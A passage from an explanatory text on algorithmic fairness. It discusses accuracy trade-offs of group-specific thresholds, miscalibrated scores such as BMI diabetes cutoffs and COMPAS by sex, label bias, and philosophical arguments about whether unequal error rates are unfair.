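A 30% fall in profit is hard to compare with a 9% rise in crime, and neither can be compared directly with a loss of accuracy. The invented lender with a cutoff of 0.7 loses half its profit under demographic parity, whether it accepts 200 more people in group B or refuses 200 in group A. But refusing people lowers accuracy, while accepting more raises it from 65% to 67%, because the new borrowers are more likely to repay than to default.

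If the lender refuses people instead, accuracy falls to 59%. A study that reported only accuracy would show that parity improved accuracy in one case and greatly reduced it in the other, even though the lender would lose $20,000 in both.

A loss can look large as a percentage of profit because profit is the difference between two bigger sums. With its single cutoff, the lender earns $96,000 from its good loans and loses $56,000 on its bad ones, leaving a profit of $40,000. Parity costs it half of that profit, but only about a fifth of what it earns from good loans. The same dollar loss would be a smaller percentage of profit for a lender with wider margins.

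### Programmes with few places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports almost no loss of accuracy in four programmes that offer help to a limited number of people. Three of the cases came from work with governments. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador most likely to drop out. San José had more than 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties, too many to inspect every year. The fourth case used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and imagined a service that could advise 1,000 struggling projects.

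They measured fairness as equal opportunity among the people who need help. To choose thresholds, they ranked the people in each group by score and calculated, for each person, what share of the group's members in need the programme would reach if it stopped there. They then filled the places in order of that share, lowest first, so that the share reached rose at the same pace in every group until the places ran out. They set the thresholds with data from one period and tested them on people from a later one, as a real programme would have to do.

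Before the correction, the share of people in need whom the chosen models selected in Kansas was 40% to 100% higher among white people than among Black people. Afterwards, the two shares were about equal. In all four settings, the share of places that went to people who needed them (the PPV) changed by no more than one percentage point, which in Kansas is five of the 500 places.

This is partly because the TPRs of two groups can differ by a large ratio but a small amount. A programme with few places reaches only a small share of the people who need it, so one group's TPR can be twice the other's even when moving a few places would equalise them. For example, the bank that could afford only 80 loans gave 60 to group A and 20 to group B. It can equalise the TPRs by moving 14 loans to group B without losing accuracy, since everyone with a loan still scores 0.8.

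The bank can do this without lowering its PPV for up to 235 loans. After that, group B has no more applicants who score 0.8. With 400 loans, the bank would have to refuse 82 people in group A who score 0.8 and accept 82 in group B who score 0.6, which would lower its PPV from 80% to 75.9%.

Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation. When places are scarce, the threshold is high, and many people in real need score just above or just below it. A programme can then equalise the TPRs with small changes to the thresholds. They expect larger accuracy losses in programmes with more places, and in those whose model predicts much better for one group than for another.

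The evidence on whether scarcity affects the loss is mixed. Losses were clear in Broward, where the court detained 30% of defendants, and less clear in El Salvador, where the programme would have reached about 3% of students. But when Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places in the Kansas programme, PPV was almost the same with and without equal TPRs at every number they tried. The Broward and El Salvador studies also required different kinds of parity and measured the loss differently, so scarcity may explain only some of the difference between their results.

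Even if the programmes had reported accuracy, a real loss could have been too small to notice. A one-point fall in PPV in El Salvador would mean choosing 100 students who would not drop out in place of 100 who would. That adds 200 wrong decisions among about 300,000 students, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

Results were less reliable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Kansas data, and their gap with white people varied more after the correction. Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This did not improve the PPV, and it was worse at equalising the TPRs when the group was small, probably because a model can look unusually good on a few people by chance. When they resampled the data so that Hispanic people were more than 20% of the population, the problem largely disappeared.

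A more recent study of students, *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to simulate a common situation, in which a college buys a prediction system and cannot change its model. It tested six ways of correcting the system's outputs, including group-specific thresholds. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps between groups. Two of them favoured groups that were already ahead, because the software used group size to identify which groups were disadvantaged.

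The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Rodolfa and colleagues chose one measure of parity and enforced it directly. McConvey and colleagues judged every correction by three measures, for groups defined by age, gender and residency. When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems guarantee that some gaps will remain. One of their corrections also set thresholds so that half of every group would be predicted to succeed, regardless of how many actually did. Their results are a reason for caution about ready-made corrections, but they do not show that well-chosen thresholds must lose much accuracy.

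### Would a better method lose less?

Thresholds might lose more accuracy than necessary if the model's scores are poor, as in the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods intended to lose less accuracy by changing the training data or the training itself. Cruz and Hardt tested whether these methods succeed, and argue that earlier comparisons contained two mistakes.

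One mistake was to compare methods at different levels of parity. Developers usually set thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, while most other methods leave a gap. Closing the last few points of a gap loses the most accuracy, so the thresholds looked worse than they were. The other mistake was to compare methods that started from models of different quality. A new method could win because its model predicted better, even if it was no better at reaching parity.

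Cruz and Hardt address this with a procedure they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair, keep its scores, and choose new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy alone. The result shows how accurate the model's scores could be without any constraint. For example, suppose a fairness-trained model gets 78% of decisions right with a five-point gap in error rates, while an ordinary model gets 80% right with a 20-point gap. Neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy only to 79%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and with suitable thresholds it would probably be more accurate at a five-point gap too.

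The researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people. Five came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance. The sixth was a survey of medical spending. The main experiments compared four racial groups and measured the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. For each task, the researchers trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, unprocessed all 1,000 models, and picked the most accurate. They then found this model's best thresholds at each tolerance, in steps of one percentage point.

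On every dataset, that single model with group-specific thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of parity, within the margin of error. A designer could therefore ignore fairness while training the model and choose the thresholds afterwards. The counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues did not arise, perhaps because modern methods produce scores close to the true probabilities on data like this.

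On three of the five census datasets, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have benefited from extra computing, since one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. In each case, the final step was still to set separate group thresholds on the best available scores.

In the experiments, the gap to be corrected also depended on which groups were included. On the income data with four racial groups, the most accurate model had a 38-point gap in error rates. The gap was 16 points when the data included only Black and white people. A study that compares two groups may therefore find a smaller loss of accuracy than one that compares four, even with the same survey and method.

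These results apply to equalized odds and to data that fit in a table, such as age and income. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they left out many published methods that had no usable software. Of the methods they compared, the simplest lost the least accuracy on these datasets. The remaining loss comes from the data and the chosen measure of parity, so a more elaborate way of training the same kind of model is unlikely to remove it.

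### When separate thresholds seem to cost nothing

Some studies find that group-specific thresholds improve fairness and accuracy together. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, say that a single threshold does worse on both because it is less flexible. In one of their examples, a model judges whether celebrities in photographs are attractive, and its scores are distributed differently for men and women. Their method estimates these distributions and searches for the pair of thresholds that best combines accuracy with parity.

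This cannot happen with true probabilities, but it can happen when the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, as it did to a small extent in the credit data, or when the single threshold was set in the wrong place. The apparent gain then comes from correcting a mistake, and it can hide the accuracy lost to parity.

The same problem affects a more recent study of software that tries to detect AI-written text. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors with a cutoff of 0.5 were more likely to wrongly flag short human-written texts as AI-generated. Its method, FairOPT, sets separate thresholds for 60 groups of texts, defined by length (three categories), style (five personality traits that another model infers from the writing), formal or informal language, and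 positive or negative sentiment.

Jung and colleagues tested FairOPT with nine detectors and texts from three collections. They calculated the gap between the highest and lowest groups on five measures, including acceptance rates, error rates and PPV. They summarise the result as a 27.4% reduction in disparity with a loss of less than 0.1% in accuracy, but their detailed figures are slightly different. The average gap fell from 88.7 points to 61.3, a drop of 27.4 points, or 31%. Accuracy fell from 63.76% to 63.41%, a loss of 0.35 points. Accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.8 points on two of the collections and rose by 0.4 on the third.

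The loss is small on any of these figures, but separate thresholds may not be the cause. In a simpler version with 15 groups, the thresholds that FairOPT learned all lay between 0.970 and 0.998. They differ far less from one another than from 0.5, so a single threshold of about 0.98 might have removed much of the disparity. Jung and colleagues compared their method only with single thresholds of 0.5 and 0.29, so their results cannot separate the effect of raising the threshold for everyone from the effect of varying it by group.

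Some of the remaining 61-point gap may be due to chance. The test set had 4,779 texts, or about 80 for each of the 60 groups, and only some of those count towards any one error rate. With so many small groups, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ considerably even if the detector's true error rate were the same for every group.

### Estimating the smallest possible loss

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve at each level of parity. A bank that loses three points of accuracy through parity could use this estimate to judge whether a better rule could lose only one. The method needs only each person's group and probability of the outcome, and doesn't require training a new classifier.

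Without a constraint, the best decision about someone who will repay with probability p is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The average of this error probability over all applicants is the lowest possible error rate. That rate is 30% in groups A and B, so no rule based on the scores can get more than 70% of decisions right.

Parity makes the calculation harder because the thresholds depend on the data. Sharma and colleagues use Zeng and colleagues' formulas to estimate the thresholds for a given strength of correction from part of the list, and use the rest to estimate the error rate and the gap between groups. They strengthen the correction if the gap is too large and weaken it if the gap is smaller than necessary. They repeat this to trace the whole curve, from no constraint to exact parity. The method covers demographic parity and equal opportunity.

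They tested their estimate of the minimum error rate on artificial data, on images that many people had labelled, and on Adult, an older census dataset about income. At each level of parity, the estimated minimum was below the error rates of all the fairness methods they compared it with, except a program that calculates a looser limit that perhaps no real classifier can reach. The gap between a method's error rate and the estimated minimum is the part of the loss that a better method might avoid.

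A group's threshold is estimated with less certainty when the group is small. For demographic parity, Sharma and colleagues give a sample size sufficient to estimate the threshold to a chosen precision. Halving the group's share of the population can multiply that sample size by 16 if the strength of correction stays the same.

The estimate also depends on having the right probabilities. For the Adult data, they came from an ordinary logistic regression, so a better model might have a lower error than the estimated minimum. Overconfident probabilities make the estimate too low. If the bank's model gave scores of 0.1 and 0.9 to people whose true probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8, the estimated minimum error for groups A and B would be 25% instead of 30%, and the bank might look for a 25% rule that does not exist.

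## What if the score is wrong for one group?

In both group A and group B, 60% of people with a score of 0.6 repay. With many real scores, though, the same number can mean different risks in different groups. Doctors, courts and lenders often set cutoffs on such raw numbers, for example a patient's body mass index or a defendant's COMPAS score. When the risks differ, a single cutoff sets a different risk threshold for each group. Using separate cutoffs can make the risk threshold the same for everyone.

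### Cutoffs on points and cutoffs on risk

Suppose the bank scores applicants from one to four points. Most applicants belong to group E. The rest belong to group F, whose members repay more often than members of E with the same score.

| Points | Would repay in E | Would repay in F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 85% | 95% |

As before, the bank gains $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a bad one, so it breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment. If four-fifths of the applicants at each score belong to group E, the overall repayment rate is 67% at two points and 77% at three. A bank that does not separate the groups will set its cutoff at three points.

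The bank then refuses people in group F who have two points, although they are just as likely to repay as people in group E who have three points and get loans. If it lowers group F's cutoff to two points, it lends to everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying and to nobody else. It also earns an average of $50 on each new loan.

Let r_g(s) be the chance of repayment for someone in group g with s points. To require the same minimum chance of repayment, c, from everyone, the bank sets each group's cutoff at the number of points where r_g(s) = c. The groups then have separate thresholds in points but share a single threshold for the chance of repayment.

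Thresholds chosen for parity instead move the groups away from a common standard of risk. Correcting the score usually leaves acceptance and error rates unequal across groups. A proposal for group-specific cutoffs is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the cutoffs apply to score points or to risk.

### Diabetes and body mass index

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors, recommends screening adults aged 35 to 70 for diabetes if their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is at least 25. For Asian Americans, it suggests that doctors consider a cutoff of 23.

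The cutoff is lower because diabetes risk differs between groups at the same BMI. In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) estimated that among 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, 1.4% of White, 3.0% of Hispanic, 3.5% of Black and 3.8% of Asian Americans have diabetes. One likely explanation for the Asian figure, according to *Clinical performance and health equity implications*, is that Asian adults have more body fat than White adults at any given BMI.

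Doctors could also calculate each patient's risk and apply a cutoff to that. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues did this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), using a national health survey of about 18,000 adults and a cutoff of 1.5%, roughly the risk above which the benefits of screening outweigh its drawbacks. When their model used only age and BMI, its estimates were wrong for some groups. Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1% had diabetes about 2% of the time, while White patients with an estimated risk of 2% had it slightly less than 1.5% of the time. The errors remained when the researchers added other facts, including family history, waist size and income.

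*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of wrong screening decisions by a model that omits race. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 has an estimated risk of 1.15% and does not qualify for screening, although the true rate among such patients is close to 2%. A 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 has an estimated risk of 1.9% and qualifies, although the true rate is 1.3%. A model that includes race gets both decisions right.

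Separate BMI cutoffs increase screening of Asian Americans, but separate risk cutoffs chosen for parity would reduce it. Once the model includes race, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients have a risk above 1.5%. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cutoff for Asian patients to about 2.5% and lower it for White patients to about 1%.

The benefit of correcting the score is small. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian patients, 93% of White patients and at least 96% of Black and Hispanic patients would get the same decision with or without race in the model. Most of the others are close to the cutoff, where screening makes little difference on average. The researchers valued the cost of screening at $100 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at $7,000, so screening someone with a 2% risk is worth $40, and screening someone with a 1.3% risk loses $9.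 Including race in the model gains about $1.50 per person overall, with nearly $8 for Asian Americans and less than 10 cents for Black and Hispanic Americans.

Coots and colleagues conclude that these benefits may not justify using race if doing so would reduce patients' trust or encourage the belief that races are biologically different. Their argument depends on doctors being able to screen everyone who would benefit. If doctors could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, the cutoff would be about 6%, and including race would help minority patients roughly ten times as much. Screening someone with a 6% risk is worth $320, so a mistake near that cutoff costs far more than one near the cutoff used when screening isn't limited. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about rationing.

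### Women and men with the same COMPAS score

COMPAS has a similar fault, because its scores ignore sex and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the scale. Rounding risks to a ten-point scale can create mismatches between groups, but never of more than one point, so it cannot fully explain the difference.

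If a court detained everyone with a score of 7 or higher, it would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. It would need a cutoff of about 9 for women to hold them to the same standard as men. Some places, including Wisconsin, instead use risk tools that account for sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a court with such a tool could detain fewer people, particularly women, without increasing crime.

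Checking the scores by race would not have revealed this problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended, as did 61% of Black defendants with the same score.

### When the records measure the wrong thing

Researchers can find errors like these only if they know what happened to people, and often they have only a substitute for that information. For example, a court wants to know who would commit a crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

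Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups commit a crime after their release. The police catch two-thirds of the offenders in the first group but one-third in the second, and they never arrest an innocent person. The arrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A model trained on arrests will give the first group scores twice as high, and those scores will be calibrated when checked against arrest records.

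The court could correct the scores if it knew how many offenders the police caught. If q_g is the share they catch in group g, and it is the same at every level of risk, then

P(arrest | s, g) = q_g × P(crime | s, g).

To detain people with at least a 30% chance of committing a crime, the court would set the arrest-score cutoff at 20% for the first group and 10% for the second.

But the same arrest rates could also arise if 40% of the first group and 20% of the second commit crimes, and the police catch half of the offenders in each. Cutoffs of 20% and 10% would then be a mistake, because the court would detain people in the first group only above a 40% risk and people in the second above a 20% risk. The arrest records would look the same in both cases, so the court could not tell which cutoffs were right without other evidence about policing.

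Arrest data appear to be more biased for some crimes than for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp showing that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matches both victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. But for drug crimes, there is evidence that the police are substantially more likely to arrest minority offenders than white ones. A court therefore has a better case for adjusting scores that predict drug arrests, although it would still have to estimate the size of the adjustment. This is less of a problem for lenders, because a missed payment is the event they want to predict.

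Diabetes researchers are in a better position still, because they can compare a biased label with a more accurate one. The national health survey recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes, and it included a blood test for everyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict doctors' diagnoses, then checked it against a label that also used the blood tests. The model underestimated risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps because they had less access to doctors. The model already included race, so including race was not enough to correct the error. With the blood tests, the researchers could measure the error and train a better model.

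Parity does not reliably solve this problem either. If the label is wrong, the true and false positive rates are wrong too, so Hardt and colleagues advise users of their method to choose reliable outcomes. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so a biased label cannot affect it. But demographic parity would hold the two groups to the same standard of risk only if their true risks had the same distribution, and the court does not know whether they do.

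### Calibrated scores can still discriminate

A score can be calibrated against the right outcome and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant but applies a 30% cutoff to everyone. In both the Black and white groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses past arrests and other information to assign Black defendants a risk of 10%, 20% or 40%, and detains those at 40%. The official ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%, so all of them are released.

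The score gives every white defendant a 20% risk. It is calibrated because 20% of them reoffend, but no white defendant reaches the cutoff, however dangerous. If a quarter of Black defendants have a 40% risk, the official detains them and no white defendants.

A different threshold cannot fix this score. All white defendants have the same score, so any cutoff will detain all of them or none. A lottery could equalise the detention rates, but it would be as likely to detain a safe white defendant as a dangerous one. To tell them apart, the court needs the information that the official ignored.

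A bank can use calibrated scores to discriminate against a group it dislikes. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe one that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white people in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse reliable Black borrowers who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in which American lenders avoided minority neighbourhoods.

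Someone who sees only the scores and outcomes may be unable to tell whether a model's designer hid information about a group or never had it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a designer could add random noise to one group's data before training a model. The group's scores would then cluster around its average, as they do in group C, and would still be calibrated. The researchers found no evidence that any organisation had done this deliberately, but they point out that carelessness can have the same effect. An auditor therefore needs to examine the model and the available data as well as the scores and outcomes.

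Broad categories such as "low risk" and "high risk" can also hide different thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which two groups reoffend at the same rate within each category, but members of one group are labelled high risk at a lower probability of reoffending. With only two categories, this kind of calibration means that the positive and negative predictive values are each equal across groups.

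### Two explanations for the same data

Even complete data on people's groups, scores and outcomes may not show what needs fixing. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two scenarios that can be applied to a lender. In both, the applicants are split equally between two groups, and 88% of the first group and 12% of the second would repay.

In one scenario, the lender knows each applicant's financial record and something that reveals their group, such as the languages they speak at home. Among people who would repay, financial records are unrelated to group, and the same is true among people who would not. The most accurate score is

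score = financial record + group,

where group is 1 for people in the first group and −1 for people in the second. The lender is judging people partly by their group, and an obvious remedy is to use only their financial records.

In the other scenario, the chance of repayment depends only on an applicant's wealth, and the first group is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth, so the lender has no reason to consider group membership.

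Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the two scenarios produce exactly the same combinations of group, score and outcome. For example, a score of 0.5 means a 73% chance of repayment in both. Suppose one applicant from each group has this score. In the first scenario, their financial records are −0.5 and 1.5, so the applicant from the second group has a much better record but the same score. In the second scenario, the two applicants are equally wealthy.

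Equalized odds requires the same correction in both scenarios. The lender subtracts 1 from the first group's scores and adds 1 to the second group's, which is the same as setting the groups' cutoffs two points apart. In the first scenario, the decision no longer depends on group membership, only on the financial record. In the second, the correction brings group membership into a decision that had not used it, so equally wealthy people may get different answers.

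No test based only on groups, scores and outcomes can show which scenario is true. In both, the original score is calibrated but violates equalized odds. The applicants' other data would not settle the question either, unless the lender knew what those data meant and how they were causally related. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of unfairness.

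### Predict first, then choose thresholds

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that a designer who wants more equal results should still include race in a model when it improves predictions. They consider a college that wants to admit students who will get good grades and also wants to admit more Black students. In their view, the college should first predict grades as accurately as it can, using race if that helps. Its preference for equity should affect only the thresholds it then chooses, and it may set a lower one for Black applicants.

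A model without race may rank people wrongly within a group. Suppose test results predict college grades well for white applicants, but school grades are a better predictor for Black applicants. A model without race will give too much weight to Black applicants' test results. The college can admit more Black applicants by lowering their cutoff, but it will still pass over some of the strongest. With race in the model, it could admit the same number of Black students and choose those with better prospects. If adding race changed every prediction within a group by the same amount, as it does in groups E and F, the ranking within each group would stay the same, and separate cutoffs on the original score would work just as well.

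Using national data on American students, Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors found that including race could raise both the predicted grades of admitted students and the share who were Black. Much of the benefit came from ranking Black applicants more accurately.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also recommend separating predictions from policy. For example, a court might decide that detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children, and set a higher threshold for single parents without changing anyone's estimated risk. They recommend including group membership in the model when the same fact predicts different levels of risk in different groups. If Black people who sell drugs are more likely than other sellers to have been arrested for it, a model that includes race can give their past drug arrests less weight.

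This works only if the outcome the model predicts is measured accurately. If the model predicts future drug arrests instead of crimes, including race may help it predict whom the police will arrest and may make it overstate the risk for Black defendants even more.

### Small groups and unstable thresholds

Setting a separate cutoff for a small group is difficult because there may be too few records to estimate its risk. Suppose the bank has records for 100 people in group F with two points, of whom 75 repaid. The 95% confidence interval for their repayment rate runs from about 66% to 84%, so the bank cannot be confident that lending to them is profitable. If the observed rate were still 75%, the bank would need nearly 300 records to rule out a true rate of 70%.

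The diabetes cutoffs show how large this uncertainty can be. Aggarwal and colleagues used data on 19,335 adults to estimate the BMI at which a 35-year-old in each minority group has the same diabetes risk as a White 35-year-old with a BMI of 25. Their estimate for Asian Americans was 20, with a range from below 18.5 to 23. The data were consistent with both keeping the existing cutoff of 23 and screening almost everyone in the group.

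Larger datasets can narrow the range. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021) used the medical records of 1.47 million people in England. It found that South Asian people with a BMI of 23.9 (range 23.6 to 24.0) had the same risk of developing diabetes as White people with a BMI of 30. An earlier London study with only 842 South Asian participants had estimated 25.2. Official guidance used a cutoff of 27.5.

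Even this study's ranges for its smallest group may be too narrow. Its Arab BMI cutoff is 26.6, with a range of 26.5 to 27.0, but only 143 Arab people in the data developed diabetes. With so few cases, chance alone could easily move the measured rate by about 16% in either direction. The published range for another Arab cutoff, equivalent to a White BMI of 25, is 21.8 to 22.0, which excludes the study's own estimate of 22.1.

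Combining small groups makes estimates more stable but can hide real differences. In the English data, the cutoff was 26.9 for Chinese people, three points higher than for South Asian people. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* likewise found that diabetes was more common among Filipino and South Asian members of a Californian health plan than among Chinese members. A single cutoff for all Asian Americans will be too high for some of these groups or too low for others.

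Doctors could avoid estimating separate BMI cutoffs by screening everyone aged 35 to 70, whatever their BMI. *Screening for Prediabetes and Diabetes* found that this approach gave the most similar results across racial and ethnic groups. It would also mean testing many more healthy people.

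## Is it fair to hold people to different thresholds?

Under the most accurate rule with equal true positive rates, the bank refuses 250 of the 300 people in group A who score 0.6 but lends to all 200 people in group B with the same score, who are equally safe. Someone refused in group A could reasonably ask why their group made the difference. But with a single cutoff of 0.5, the bank refuses half of group B's reliable borrowers and only 22% of group A's, and a reliable borrower in group B could ask the same thing. Much of the moral debate is about whether both complaints are sound.

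### Equal risks and unequal harms

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it is often best to treat people with similar risks similarly, whatever their group. They draw on Gary Becker's account of discrimination, in which an employer gives up profit to avoid dealing with members of a group. A bank that follows the equalized-odds rule also gives up profit, because it refuses most people in group A who score 0.6 and lends to some in group B who score 0.4. Unlike Becker's employer, a bank that wants parity is not trying to avoid group A, but it still refuses applicants in that group a loan that equally safe applicants in group B would get.

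They allow exceptions to a single threshold. Different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth over time, and a college may want different admission standards if all its students benefit from a diverse class. Neither reason supports parity itself, because the standards that best serve these aims may not equalise any of the usual rates.

People with the same risk may also have different amounts at stake. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a mistaken decision, and that the choice of threshold expresses this weight. For a court, let TP be the value of detaining someone who would reoffend and FP the value of detaining someone who would not. Let FN be the value of releasing someone who would reoffend and TN the value of releasing someone who would not. The court should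 then detain anyone whose risk is above

(TN − FP)/(TN − FP + TP − FN).

Suppose we count correct decisions as doing no harm, and releasing someone who reoffends as three times as bad as detaining someone who would not. The threshold for detention is then a 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, risk of reoffending. If needless detention does twice as much harm to members of one group, their threshold is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. Long sees many reasons to believe that detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for them. This argument would apply even if both groups reoffended at the same rate, and the thresholds it supports would equalise error rates only by chance.

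Defenders of an equal standard can accept different thresholds in some cases, but they object to changing thresholds merely because the groups' error rates differ.

### A complaint about grades

Long uses students' grades to test whether a gap in error rates is unfair in itself. A teacher marks papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve one.

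| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that get a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that deserve an A but get a B | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserves an A but gets a B, and complains that students who deserve an A are four times as likely to get the wrong grade in Section 2 as in Section 1. Long accepts that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but sees no unfairness to Section 2. A grade of B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1. Long argues that people with no reason to prefer being in the other group cannot claim that the procedure is unfair to their own.

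The point is stronger if the teacher marks Section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, three of them wrong. The error rate among Section 1's A papers is then 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%. But a B in Section 1 now has a 25% chance of being wrong, so Filbert should prefer Section 2, even though its error rate is higher.

The argument is convincing if the teacher ignores the section when marking, because Filbert's paper would get the same grade in either section. It is weaker if the teacher considers the section. A teacher who knows that most papers in Section 2 deserve a B might give a borderline paper a B there and an A in Section 1. The Bs could be equally reliable in both sections, yet Filbert would have good reason to prefer Section 1. The same problem arises with scores that use group membership to stay calibrated, such as the diabetes models that include race. Two people who differ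 only in their group can get different scores, and one of them may have reason to wish they belonged to the other group.

Long also considers a case where a high score brings a benefit, in which a government gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. With a single threshold, the false positive rate would again be higher for Black defendants, so equalising it would mean giving cash to fewer Black defendants or to more white ones at lower risk. Equalising true positive rates would usually have the same effect. Parity helps the disadvantaged group in the detention case because a high score there leads to harm. A principle of helping that group would therefore explain the appeal of parity better than a principle of equal error rates.

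### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that none of the proposed parity measures is necessary for fair prediction, except perhaps calibration within groups. One perfectly fair procedure that violates a measure is enough to show that the measure is not necessary.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to one of two rooms, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The procedure uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other procedure could be expected to predict better.

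Suppose that in Room 1, 12 people each have a coin labelled 0.75 and eight each have a coin labelled 0.125. In Room 2, ten people each have a coin labelled 0.6 and ten each have a coin labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, but the other results differ.

| Result | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
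| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Hedden checks 11 proposed criteria, and the procedure violates all of them except calibration within groups. As with groups C and D, the violations arise because the coins in Room 2 are closer to even and therefore harder to predict. Yet it would be strange to call the procedure unfair to the people in Room 2.

Hedden argues that even if people won or lost money depending on the predictions, the procedure would not treat anyone differently because of their room. This answers the possible objection that guesses about coins cannot be unfair because they harm nobody.

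Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, so it does not rule out group-specific thresholds in decisions. Hedden lists such thresholds among the ways a society might respond to injustice without changing a fair prediction. If the argument succeeds, unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but they can still be evidence that something is wrong.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that each label describes one person's own coin, while most risk scores come from data about other people. Someone can toss a coin a thousand times to learn its bias, but a court cannot keep releasing the same defendant to learn their risk, so it relies on what similar defendants did.

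One car insurer might set a driver's premium from that driver's own record, while another uses the records of people of the same age and sex. The second insurer makes the driver pay for how others drive. Viganò and colleagues hold that this is wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. A court or insurer that relies on other people's data might then have a duty to keep the harm from its mistakes in proportion between groups, and equalized odds could be one way to do so.

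Some philosophers deny that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Schauer, for example, argues that even evidence about a single person relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that one can generalise from a person's own past without using anyone else's. Their argument allows that a parity measure may be necessary for ordinary predictions, but it does not show that any particular one is.

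A second version of Hedden's example also weakens their reply. In this version, the people covered by any calibrated score for loan default or reoffending are divided at random between two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody seems to be treated unfairly because of their room. Such a score would normally be built from other people's data, so the source of the data can't explain why a gap between races would matter when a gap between rooms does not. A better explanation is that race, unlike a room, is tied to a history of oppression and affects what happens to people, as Hedden acknowledges.

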